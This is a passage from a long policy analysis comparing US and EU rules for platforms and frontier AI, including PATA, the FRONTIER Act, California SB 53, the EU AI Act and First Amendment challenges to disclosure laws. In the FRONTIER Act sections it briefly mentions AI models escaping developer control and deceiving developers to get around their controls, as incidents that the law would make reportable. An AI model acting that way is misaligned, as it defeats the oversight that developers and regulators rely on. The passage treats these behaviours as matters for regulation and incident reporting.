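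ChatGPT doesn't meet the fourth condition because most people use it to get answers from the model, not to see what other users have made. OpenAI has begun showing adverts in ChatGPT, but the service's main purpose must be to provide both adverts and other users' content. A paid chatbot without adverts would fit the definition even less. PolicyRisk's summary of S. 3292 contains the same requirement, so the current bill doesn't appear to cover ChatGPT either.

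A chatbot inside a social network is different. If X has enough American users, it counts as a platform under the bill, and Grok's public replies to posts are part of the activity on it. Researchers could ask how often X's software recommended those replies. It is less clear whether they could ask how X's sister company trained Grok, because the bill covers data from a platform and research into activity on that platform.

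### The clauses that would need redrafting

Congress could begin by expanding the definition to include companies whose service "generates text, images, audio, video or software in response to a user's request", with no requirement for adverts or content from other users. Bennet and Welch's 2023 definition is similar. This change would cover ChatGPT, but if the rest of the bill stayed the same, researchers would have a right to data that mostly doesn't exist and no clear right to the most useful records.

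The user threshold would also be a problem, as it is under the DSA. Congress could count people who use a model through other companies' products, but the threshold would still miss a powerful model with few users. This is one reason for a separate law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act.

The list of excluded data would need particular care because PATA protects private messages "between users", and a conversation with a chatbot has only one user. If Congress changed only the definition of a platform, the exclusion would not cover these conversations. Researchers could request a teenager's intimate conversations with ChatGPT but not the private messages the same teenager sent to a friend. The FTC's safeguards would apply, but few users would consider them adequate.

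Excluding all chatbot conversations would solve the privacy problem but remove the best evidence of how people use the product. A reasonable compromise would give researchers the conversations that users chose to donate, along with statistics the company calculates from the rest. A researcher could then learn how often conversations about suicide led to a crisis hotline without reading any of them.

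PATA's rule that projects must study "activity on a platform" would also need to change. As written, it would allow research on what a chatbot tells its users, but probably not on tests before release, attempts to remove a model's safeguards or the company's internal use of the model. Congress would have to add the model's "development, testing and internal use" for independent researchers to study those. The data dictionaries would need the same addition, since the 2023 bill limits them to datasets about content, users, moderation and advertising.

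Some of the public disclosures would work well for chatbots. Instead of statistics on posts that break the rules, companies could publish how many harmful requests the model received and how many it refused. The rule about staff pay would be just as useful, since it could show whether a company rewards employees for keeping people in conversation. But chatbots have no equivalent of a viral post, because each person sees different answers, so a collection of test results and incident reports would suit them better than a collection of popular posts.

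The duty to explain recommendation software would only partly fit a chatbot. The 2023 definition covers systems that suggest, rank or select information, including those based on machine learning. It could apply when ChatGPT selects websites to use, but it fits less well when the model writes an answer from what it learned in training. The duty could be reworded to cover the instructions and training goals that shape the model's answers.

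The safe harbour would need to cover testing chatbots as well as collecting public information. To find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a researcher has to ask it for such advice, perhaps thousands of times and in disguised language. Both the 2023 bill and the 2025 amendment protect the collection of public information, but a chatbot's answer to one account isn't obviously public. The 2023 bill would let the FTC add categories of information, so the agency might be able to include these answers. The 2025 amendment wouldn't give the FTC that power, so a clear rule from Congress would be more important.

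Finally, the grounds for limiting access would have to include danger to the public. PATA accounts for the security of a platform's service and the privacy of its users, but not for the risk that a test transcript might help someone make a biological weapon. The NSF and the FTC would need help from an agency with the right expertise to approve projects involving such material and to review the results before publication.

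Together, these changes amount to a new part of the bill rather than a small amendment. But the approval process would stay in place. Scientific review, secure access and the right to go to court would work much the same way for records of a chatbot's behaviour as for records of a video feed.

### Capture and breadth

Critics of specialised agencies worry about "capture", where a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. Its staff meet the same few companies every week, depend on them for information and may hope to work for them later. Many economists and historians concluded that Warren and Graham's own example, the Interstate Commerce Commission, ended up protecting railways and lorry firms from competition. Congress abolished it in 1995.

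AI companies seem well placed to capture a regulator. Only a few operate at the frontier, they know far more about their models than any official does, and they pay engineers much more than a government can. Platform representatives would sit on Bennet's Code Council and help write the first draft of the standards. They would bring useful knowledge but also have a strong incentive to propose rules their companies already follow.

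A bureau inside the FTC would be somewhat harder to capture because the FTC's commissioners deal with many industries. Research access offers more protection, because if the regulator ignored a serious problem, a scientist with the right data could publish the evidence and embarrass it. This is a good reason to combine a regulator with something like PATA, and not to let the regulator choose all the research projects.

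Another objection to a digital platform commission is its breadth, since it would have authority over online shops, social networks, app stores and chatbots. Its staff might have to know about competition, child psychology and the training of language models, and urgent problems in one industry could lead them to neglect the others. Companies might also struggle to predict whether the commission would call them systemically important, because the test depends on a list of factors. Even the DSA's numerical threshold has led to lawsuits over how to count users.

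The bills' defenders can answer that the heaviest duties would apply only to the largest services, and that the FTC already covers a wider range of businesses than any digital commission would. The second point is fair, but an agency that regulates almost every online business may not be much more specialised than an FTC bureau, which weakens their argument that a new agency would have more expertise.

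Broad mandates have also become riskier in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous laws themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. If Congress gave a commission power over "platforms" and left it to decide later whether that included AI models, a judge could reject the commission's interpretation. The 2023 reference to content generated by algorithms reduces this risk, but it does not cover internal use. Companies could also challenge the disclosure rules on free-speech grounds.

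### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Bennet and Warren designed their commissions to be independent of the president, with five members, fixed terms and a limit on each party's seats. For 91 years the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to stop the president from firing such commissioners without good cause. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court upheld this protection for FTC commissioners because they exercised "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative power", as Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains.

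President Trump fired both Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, over policy disagreements, although the FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit on removal violated the Constitution's separation of powers, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*). The ruling also applies to other multi-member agencies if they exercise executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*.

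A digital commission that investigated and fined companies would exercise executive power. Congress could still create one with five members and staggered terms, but the president could dismiss any member at any time. The limit on how many members may belong to one party might survive, since the ruling concerned removal, but it would not oblige a Republican president to appoint Democrats.

The consequences would be most serious for Warren and Graham's bill. A president who could fire the commissioners could press them to threaten the licence of a social network that annoyed him, or to ignore the misconduct of one that supported him. A company might obey without the commission ever opening a case. Supporters of the ruling can fairly reply that nobody elects commissioners, so officials with this much power should answer to a president whom voters can remove. That is a good argument against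 unaccountable regulators, and also against letting them license the companies that host public debate.

PATA is vulnerable to the same problem, though less obviously. The senators describe the NSF as an independent agency, but the president appoints its director. The 2023 bill forbids rejecting applicants for their political affiliation, but not for proposing a politically awkward subject, and researchers couldn't challenge a rejection in court. PolicyRisk reports that S. 3292 would also bar courts from reviewing approvals.

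The FTC's review before publication is the other weak point. Under the bill, commissioners may look only for personal information and trade secrets, but they have no deadline. If researchers found that a platform had boosted posts supporting the president shortly before an election, commissioners whom the president could dismiss would see the analysis first and could delay it without openly rejecting it.

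Congress could fix much of this without reviving independent commissions. It could let rejected applicants go to court. It could also require the FTC to object to a publication within 30 days and identify the exact passages it wants removed. The NSF already asks outside scientists to assess grant proposals, and Congress could make their judgement on these projects hard to overrule. PATA's separate right to sue platforms would remain useful even if the FTC refused to enforce the law.

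The ruling also weakens the case for creating a new commission instead of Trahan's bureau inside the FTC. Independence was one of the best reasons for a separate agency, and a federal commission can no longer guarantee it. The main remaining reasons are specialist staff and a separate budget. The EU's DSA, by contrast, requires national Coordinators to act free from outside influence. American states could still try something similar, because the ruling concerns only the president's control of federal officials.

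Any federal bill will probably have to be introduced in the next Congress. In August 2026, Modern Action still listed referral to committee as PATA's latest action. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and S. 3292 will lapse if it hasn't passed by then, as will every other pending bill. The sponsors would then have to introduce PATA again, and could change its definition of a platform.

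## The case for a separate law on frontier AI

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) both use a service's number of users to decide which rules apply to it. Supporters of a separate law for frontier AI would focus on the company that trains the model. That company decides how to test the model, who may use it and how to guard its weights, and it makes many of these decisions before releasing the model. Thieves could do as much harm with a copy of an unreleased model as with a copy of a popular one.

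The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23 with two more members from each party (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, and the EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable models.

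### Counting computing power and money

The FRONTIER Act would apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's reporting order. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, so the law could apply long before anyone knows whether the model will sell. Computing power is also a rough guide to what a model can do, since developers have generally made models more capable by using more of it.

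The heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending on AI. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

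The best argument for a separate law is that these tests would cover any model trained with enough computing power, even one with 200 customers or none.

But computing power is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. If training methods improve, a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations could be dangerous. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass new legislation to cover such a model.

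Like a user threshold, the revenue test could miss a powerful model that is not on the market. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold nothing would not count as "large", so it would not have to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or report regularly on its internal use of models.

Computing power is also a poor indicator of whether children use a product, so Utah's HB 286 combined two tests. The bill covered developers above 10^26 operations, but its child-protection duty applied to large developers' chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably use. The White House called the bill "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Combining the tests still makes sense, because some harms depend on what a model can do and others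 on who uses it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Suppose a developer has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. It belongs to the top tier, so it has the duties of all three tiers.

The company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the company judges whether a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects the weights and how it responds to incidents. It must cover decisions about using a model internally as well as releasing it. If the company makes a significant change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish its reasons.

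The framework deals only with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given someone help that is not publicly available in making a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
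- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encouraged a hundred teenagers to hurt themselves, each in a separate conversation, would fall outside this definition but clearly within the DSA's list of systemic risks, so a frontier law of this kind can't replace platform law.

When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, the risk assessments and their results. The report must be machine-readable, which should make it easier for outsiders to check and compare companies' claims. If the company uses a model only internally, it doesn't have to publish a report, but it must send the government a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

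Under the bill, the company has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control over the model, or the model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The bill excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, which is sensible because developers might otherwise avoid such tests.

Which events a law covers depends on how it defines an incident. A rival bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the AI Kill Switch Act, would exclude anything that happens during structured testing and any system the company doesn't offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill would apparently have excluded the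 breach. The FRONTIER Act has no general exclusion for testing, so the breach could have counted as a loss of control, a term that act doesn't define.

Large developers would also have to register every year, name their main owners and pay a fee. The government would publish the list of registered companies, which the Commerce Department was unwilling to do under Biden's order. Officials could not refuse registration on the grounds that a model is unsafe, so it would not be a licence.

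A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of this. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, receive the incident reports and send Congress an anonymised summary every year. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

### Judging companies by their own standards

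The objection to most frontier AI laws is that they let companies largely write the rules they are judged by. A company with a demanding framework is more likely to break it and pay a penalty than one that promises little, so such a law could push careful developers towards vaguer commitments.

A weakness of the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit is that the auditor's main task is to determine whether the company "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor can see the company's records, question its staff and examine its systems. But if the framework treats a model as dangerous only when it can design a weapon without any human help, a model that makes the work ten times easier could pass.

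The bill's sponsors have two answers. First, the Under Secretary's minimum requirements could set a standard that every framework must meet. Second, very large developers would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" (IVO), a private body with a government licence, to judge whether their frameworks and safety measures are adequate.

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill because it would create a competitive market of independent verifiers. Fathom argues that models' capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers, arguing that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful.

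At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't edit out a bad finding before the government saw it. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is good enough. If the verifier concluded that new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report that within a week.

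The verifier would also have a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to disclose any significant limits on its access. This would put it in a much stronger position than Apollo Research, whose access at OpenAI depends on an agreement with the company.

Licensed audit is a good answer to the objection, but the standard it uses is vague. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, which is 100 deaths on average. The developer predicts that the model will save 500 lives by speeding up drug research. On these estimates the model passes, but nobody can measure the risk or the benefit well, so another competent verifier could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

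Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so they would have a reason to look for lenient ones. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable precautions. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because verifiers would be immune unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

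The bill doesn't directly require a company to carry out the verifier's recommendations either, although the Under Secretary's rules could require this. Developers that had spent between $1 billion and $10 billion would undergo only the compliance audit. The answer therefore works best for the few largest companies, and it depends heavily on rules that nobody has written yet.

### Emergency orders

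If a model posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue one without warning if the danger left no time for a hearing. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and people who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

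Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. A company might therefore have to withdraw its main product for weeks without a chance to argue in court that the Secretary had the facts wrong. It could ask for a hearing from the Commerce Department, which would have 30 days to decide.

The president can dismiss the Secretary, who appoints the Under Secretary. As with a digital commission, a president could press them to act against a company he disliked. But an emergency order expires, must include reasons and goes to Congress within three days. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit presidential power, since the administration has already restricted access to Anthropic's models under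 other laws.

The word "imminent" leaves a gap in the Secretary's power to act. If a verifier concluded that a model's risks clearly outweighed its benefits but that no disaster was close, the Secretary could not issue an order, and the company might keep using the model while it argued with the verifier about what to change.

### The state laws and preemption

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and give the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and report any critical safety incident within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious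 dangers, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version is close to California's law, and neither requires an outside audit. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the three state laws "closely related" and lists all three as targets of the bill's preemption clause, which would stop states from enforcing certain laws of their own.

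The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the companies that use AI and enforce general laws such as those on consumer protection.

Companies want one set of rules because complying with fifty states' rules is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI bills that became law in 2025. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about productivity. The cost argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because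 state frontier laws resemble each other and cover only a few rich companies.

As introduced, the bill could leave a period with very little regulation. The preemption clause would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, and the government would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system. California might lose its power to enforce a framework months before any federal duty replaced it. Courts might also strike down parts of the federal law after the state laws had gone, a risk that *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum site GreaterWrong, calls "a bold bet".

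The bill also lacks whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises this, and *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it odd because the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had strong protections. Under the FRONTIER Act, an engineer could report an incident through the government's confidential channel, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing her for it. California's protections would probably survive, since they don't clearly fall within any of the three areas.

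On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. California's law is weaker than the bill on the deadline for reporting incidents but stronger on whistleblowers. A court could compare the laws provision by provision, which would keep some parts of California's law and discard others, or compare them as a whole, in which case it might struggle to rank them.

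Trahan had not released the revised bill's full text by November 29. The original, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Like PATA, the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January.

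Its sponsors would then face a new Congress, in which Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and says he would reject any bill that stops states from going further. But President Trump could veto any of these bills, and AP reports that he dislikes anything that might hold the industry back. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for frontier safety rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

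### The EU's rules for models

The EU's AI Act and the DSA both use the term "systemic risk", but with different meanings. In the AI Act, a systemic risk must come from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on the model.

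A video feed that promotes extreme diets to teenagers creates a systemic risk under the DSA, but that risk does not come from a model's advanced capabilities. Under the AI Act, a model that could help someone shut down a power grid might create a systemic risk even if few people used it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is still broader than the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, because it includes harm to fundamental rights and does not require a minimum number of deaths.

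The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of users, but a model can qualify without having any users.

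Companies with these models must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Like other makers of general-purpose models, they must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model, but Meta refused to sign.

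The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to tell whether a company is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, and to its source code. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

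The Commission sent its first information requests in August 2026, the month these powers began. It can choose its own experts, whereas American officials under the FRONTIER Act have to rely on a verifier that the company has hired.

The AI Act is less clear about internal use. Under recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. A developer using an unreleased model for AI research could rely on the first sentence, and the Commission on the second. The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by naming internal use throughout.

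Both the DSA and the AI Act apply to a model inside a service in the DSA's strict tier. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the company's risk work under the DSA is presumed to satisfy the corresponding AI Act duties, unless the model has significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. For ChatGPT, an obvious candidate for such a risk would be that its model could help someone make a weapon.

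### Who would receive the information

The table compares the federal bill with the two older state laws and the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk.

| Law | Public | Government | Auditor or evaluator | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Frameworks, reports on released models, redacted audit and verification reports, list of registered companies | Incident reports within 72 hours, summaries of risks from internal use, verification reports | Compliance auditor for large developers and licensed verifier for the very large, both with access to records, staff and systems | Only what the public receives |
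| California SB 53 | Frameworks, reports on released models | Incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | No required audit | Only what the public receives |
| New York RAISE Act | Frameworks, reports on released models | Incident reports within 72 hours | No required audit | Only what the public receives |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data, list of models with systemic risk | Technical documentation, serious incident reports, answers to information requests, access to the model for an evaluation | Experts whom the Commission may appoint | Only what the public receives |

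The DSA also requires much of this from social media companies, including risk assessments, outside audits and published reports. Its audits resemble the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits. Both laws forbid paying an auditor according to the result, but the DSA has stricter rules on other conflicts of interest. Beyond that ban, the FRONTIER Act would only bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. It is unclear whether that would exclude a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The bill's rules for licensed verifiers should be tougher.

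Published reports have similar limits in both fields. A developer could remove trade secrets and security details from its audit report, but would have to describe what it removed and why. State and federal officials could challenge a redaction in a verification report, but a journalist or scientist could not. Verification reports that the government holds would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

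The biggest difference from the DSA, shown in the last column, is that none of the four laws lets an independent researcher propose a project and obtain a developer's non-public records. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public send the government information about an incident, but it gives them no right to receive any. The AI Act has a scientific panel of independent experts who can warn the Commission about a dangerous model and ask it to request information from the developer. But the Commission chooses the panel's members, and they work on the panel's tasks, not their own research.

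The FRONTIER Act omits research access, although Trahan included it in her 2022 platform bill. Under present EU law, scientists can apply for ChatGPT's non-public data to study how it answers questions about an election. They have no equivalent right to see the transcripts of OpenAI's tests of whether the underlying model could help make a biological weapon, even if they doubt those tests.

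## The case against compelled disclosure

None of the frontier AI laws gives researchers a right to a developer's records, but some critics think even these laws compel too much disclosure. They mainly object that officials can use reports to press companies into removing lawful speech, that the reports cost money and can expose trade secrets, and that a company can disclose everything a law asks for without changing what it does. In the United States, critics also argue that some disclosure duties violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

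### Reports as a source of pressure

Suppose a state requires a video app to report twice a year how it defines "misinformation" and how many posts it removed under that definition. The law doesn't require the app to remove anything. But a state attorney general who thinks the number is too low can criticize the company in public, investigate it for something else or hint at a stricter law. The company may decide that removing more posts is the easiest way to avoid this. A user whose post is removed will find it hard to sue the attorney general, because the attorney general never ordered the removal.

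California's AB 587 required social media platforms to submit reports. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls rules like this "mandatory editorial transparency" in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024). He compares a platform's choice of posts to a newspaper editor's choice of stories, and argues that officials can't check a platform's reports without second-guessing those choices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business association, filed a brief against the law. X argued that the law forced it to speak on controversial subjects, according to *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a case summary by FIRE, an American free-speech group.

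Compelled disclosure is most dangerous when the official who receives the reports can also punish the company for how it handles lawful speech. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes close to this. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce harm to "civic discourse", which lawful posts can cause, and the European Commission can fine platforms whose response is inadequate. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) would open data to researchers without requiring platforms to reduce any kind of speech. Officials could still pressure companies informally under PATA, but they would have less to threaten them with.

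AI companies could face similar pressure. President Trump's order on "woke AI" lets suppliers disclose a model's standing instructions to show that it is ideologically neutral, so officials could use a disclosure to judge a chatbot's politics. A report of stolen model weights would be of little use for that.

### The dispute between the United States and the EU

The Trump administration has based its campaign against the DSA on this objection. Its best argument is that a platform may find it easier to apply one set of rules worldwide. If the platform removes more posts everywhere to avoid a European fine, Americans lose speech that the US Constitution protects.

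In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials he held responsible for censoring Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), an internal memo then gave examples of censorship, including fining platforms and demanding private user data to check compliance with content moderation policies. Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators demand data to check that platforms obey the law, so some ordinary European data requests could apparently count as censorship under the memo.

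On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules. Rubio called this "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people". On December 23 he barred five Europeans from the United States. Michigan Public (2025) noted that the administration was using immigration law rather than platform regulation or sanctions.

The best known of the five is Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. A State Department official called him "a mastermind" of the DSA, according to Axios' *Trump admin bars 5 Europeans* (2025). The department cited a letter he had sent Elon Musk in 2024, while still in office, warning that X would face penalties if it didn't curb illegal content. The others work for nonprofits:

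- Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which publishes research on hate speech and presses advertisers to act on it;
- Clare Melford runs the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation;
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg lead HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse.

Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident of the United States. Rubio had also found him deportable, but another court temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Breton replied that 90% of the European Parliament and all 27 member states had voted for the DSA, according to Miller Mayer's *European Leaders Denounce U.S. Travel Sanctions Attributed to ‘Censorship’*.

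The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued over the policy. On July 14, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it penalised one side of a debate, the people who want platforms to moderate more or share data with researchers. The government had cited a petition for researchers to have access to platform data among its reasons for the December measures.

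Boasberg accepted that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech. He thought the action against Breton came closer to doing this than the other four actions did. He did not rule on whether the government could exclude any particular person. By late October he had partly granted the coalition's request to clarify his order, and the two sides were still filing arguments, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

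There is little evidence that the DSA censors Americans. According to a press report that Boasberg cited, the State Department itself had looked for abuse of the DSA and found "no evidence" that member states were overreaching. That finding doesn't rule out overreach by the Commission, which handles the largest platforms, but the Commission fined X for poor transparency, not for leaving posts up.

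The policy has also harmed research. Some of the coalition's noncitizen members narrowed their work or stopped speaking in public, and the coalition suspended its in-person events in the United States. Tagliasacchi and Snyder (2026), in *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, describe researchers who used to publish openly but became anonymous or silent. A law like PATA would do less good if many of the people qualified to use it were afraid to apply.

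### The First Amendment argument

American opponents of disclosure laws want courts to strike them down, not just to persuade legislators that they are unwise. Applied to a platform's reports on content moderation, their argument runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects people and companies from having to speak as well as from having to stay silent.
2. A platform that chooses which posts to carry is expressing itself, as an editor does.
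3. A duty to explain those choices makes the platform speak about contested subjects, which is different from advertising a product.
4. Courts apply their strictest test to laws that compel such speech.
5. The state could inform the public in a less intrusive way, so the law fails the test.

The first premise is settled law. The second has strong support from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. A majority said a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. However, the Court didn't strike down either law, and sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered.

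*Moody* left most of the transparency question open. The Texas and Florida laws required platforms to explain individual removals, and the Court told the lower courts to ask whether those duties "unduly burden" expression. The Court didn't review the laws' broader disclosure rules.

Most disputes therefore turn on the third premise, because the kind of speech a law compels largely determines how closely a court will examine it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes three levels of review for AI transparency laws:

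- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech and comes from a 1980 case called *Central Hudson*. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, the most lenient, applies to some disclosures in commercial speech.

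In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to add this. Under *Zauderer*, a government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. A true statement can still be too controversial to qualify. In 2018 the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a Californian law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

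California's AB 587 tested how far this leniency extends. The 2022 law made large social media companies report to the state attorney general whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other categories, and give statistics on the posts they flagged in each. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. A district court applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had.

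In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith reversed that decision for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He accepted that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but thought its opinions about what counts as hate speech were not. Those opinions didn't become commercial just because consumers might want them. Consumers might also want to know which political parties a platform's managers support, and a state plainly couldn't treat that as ordinary product information.

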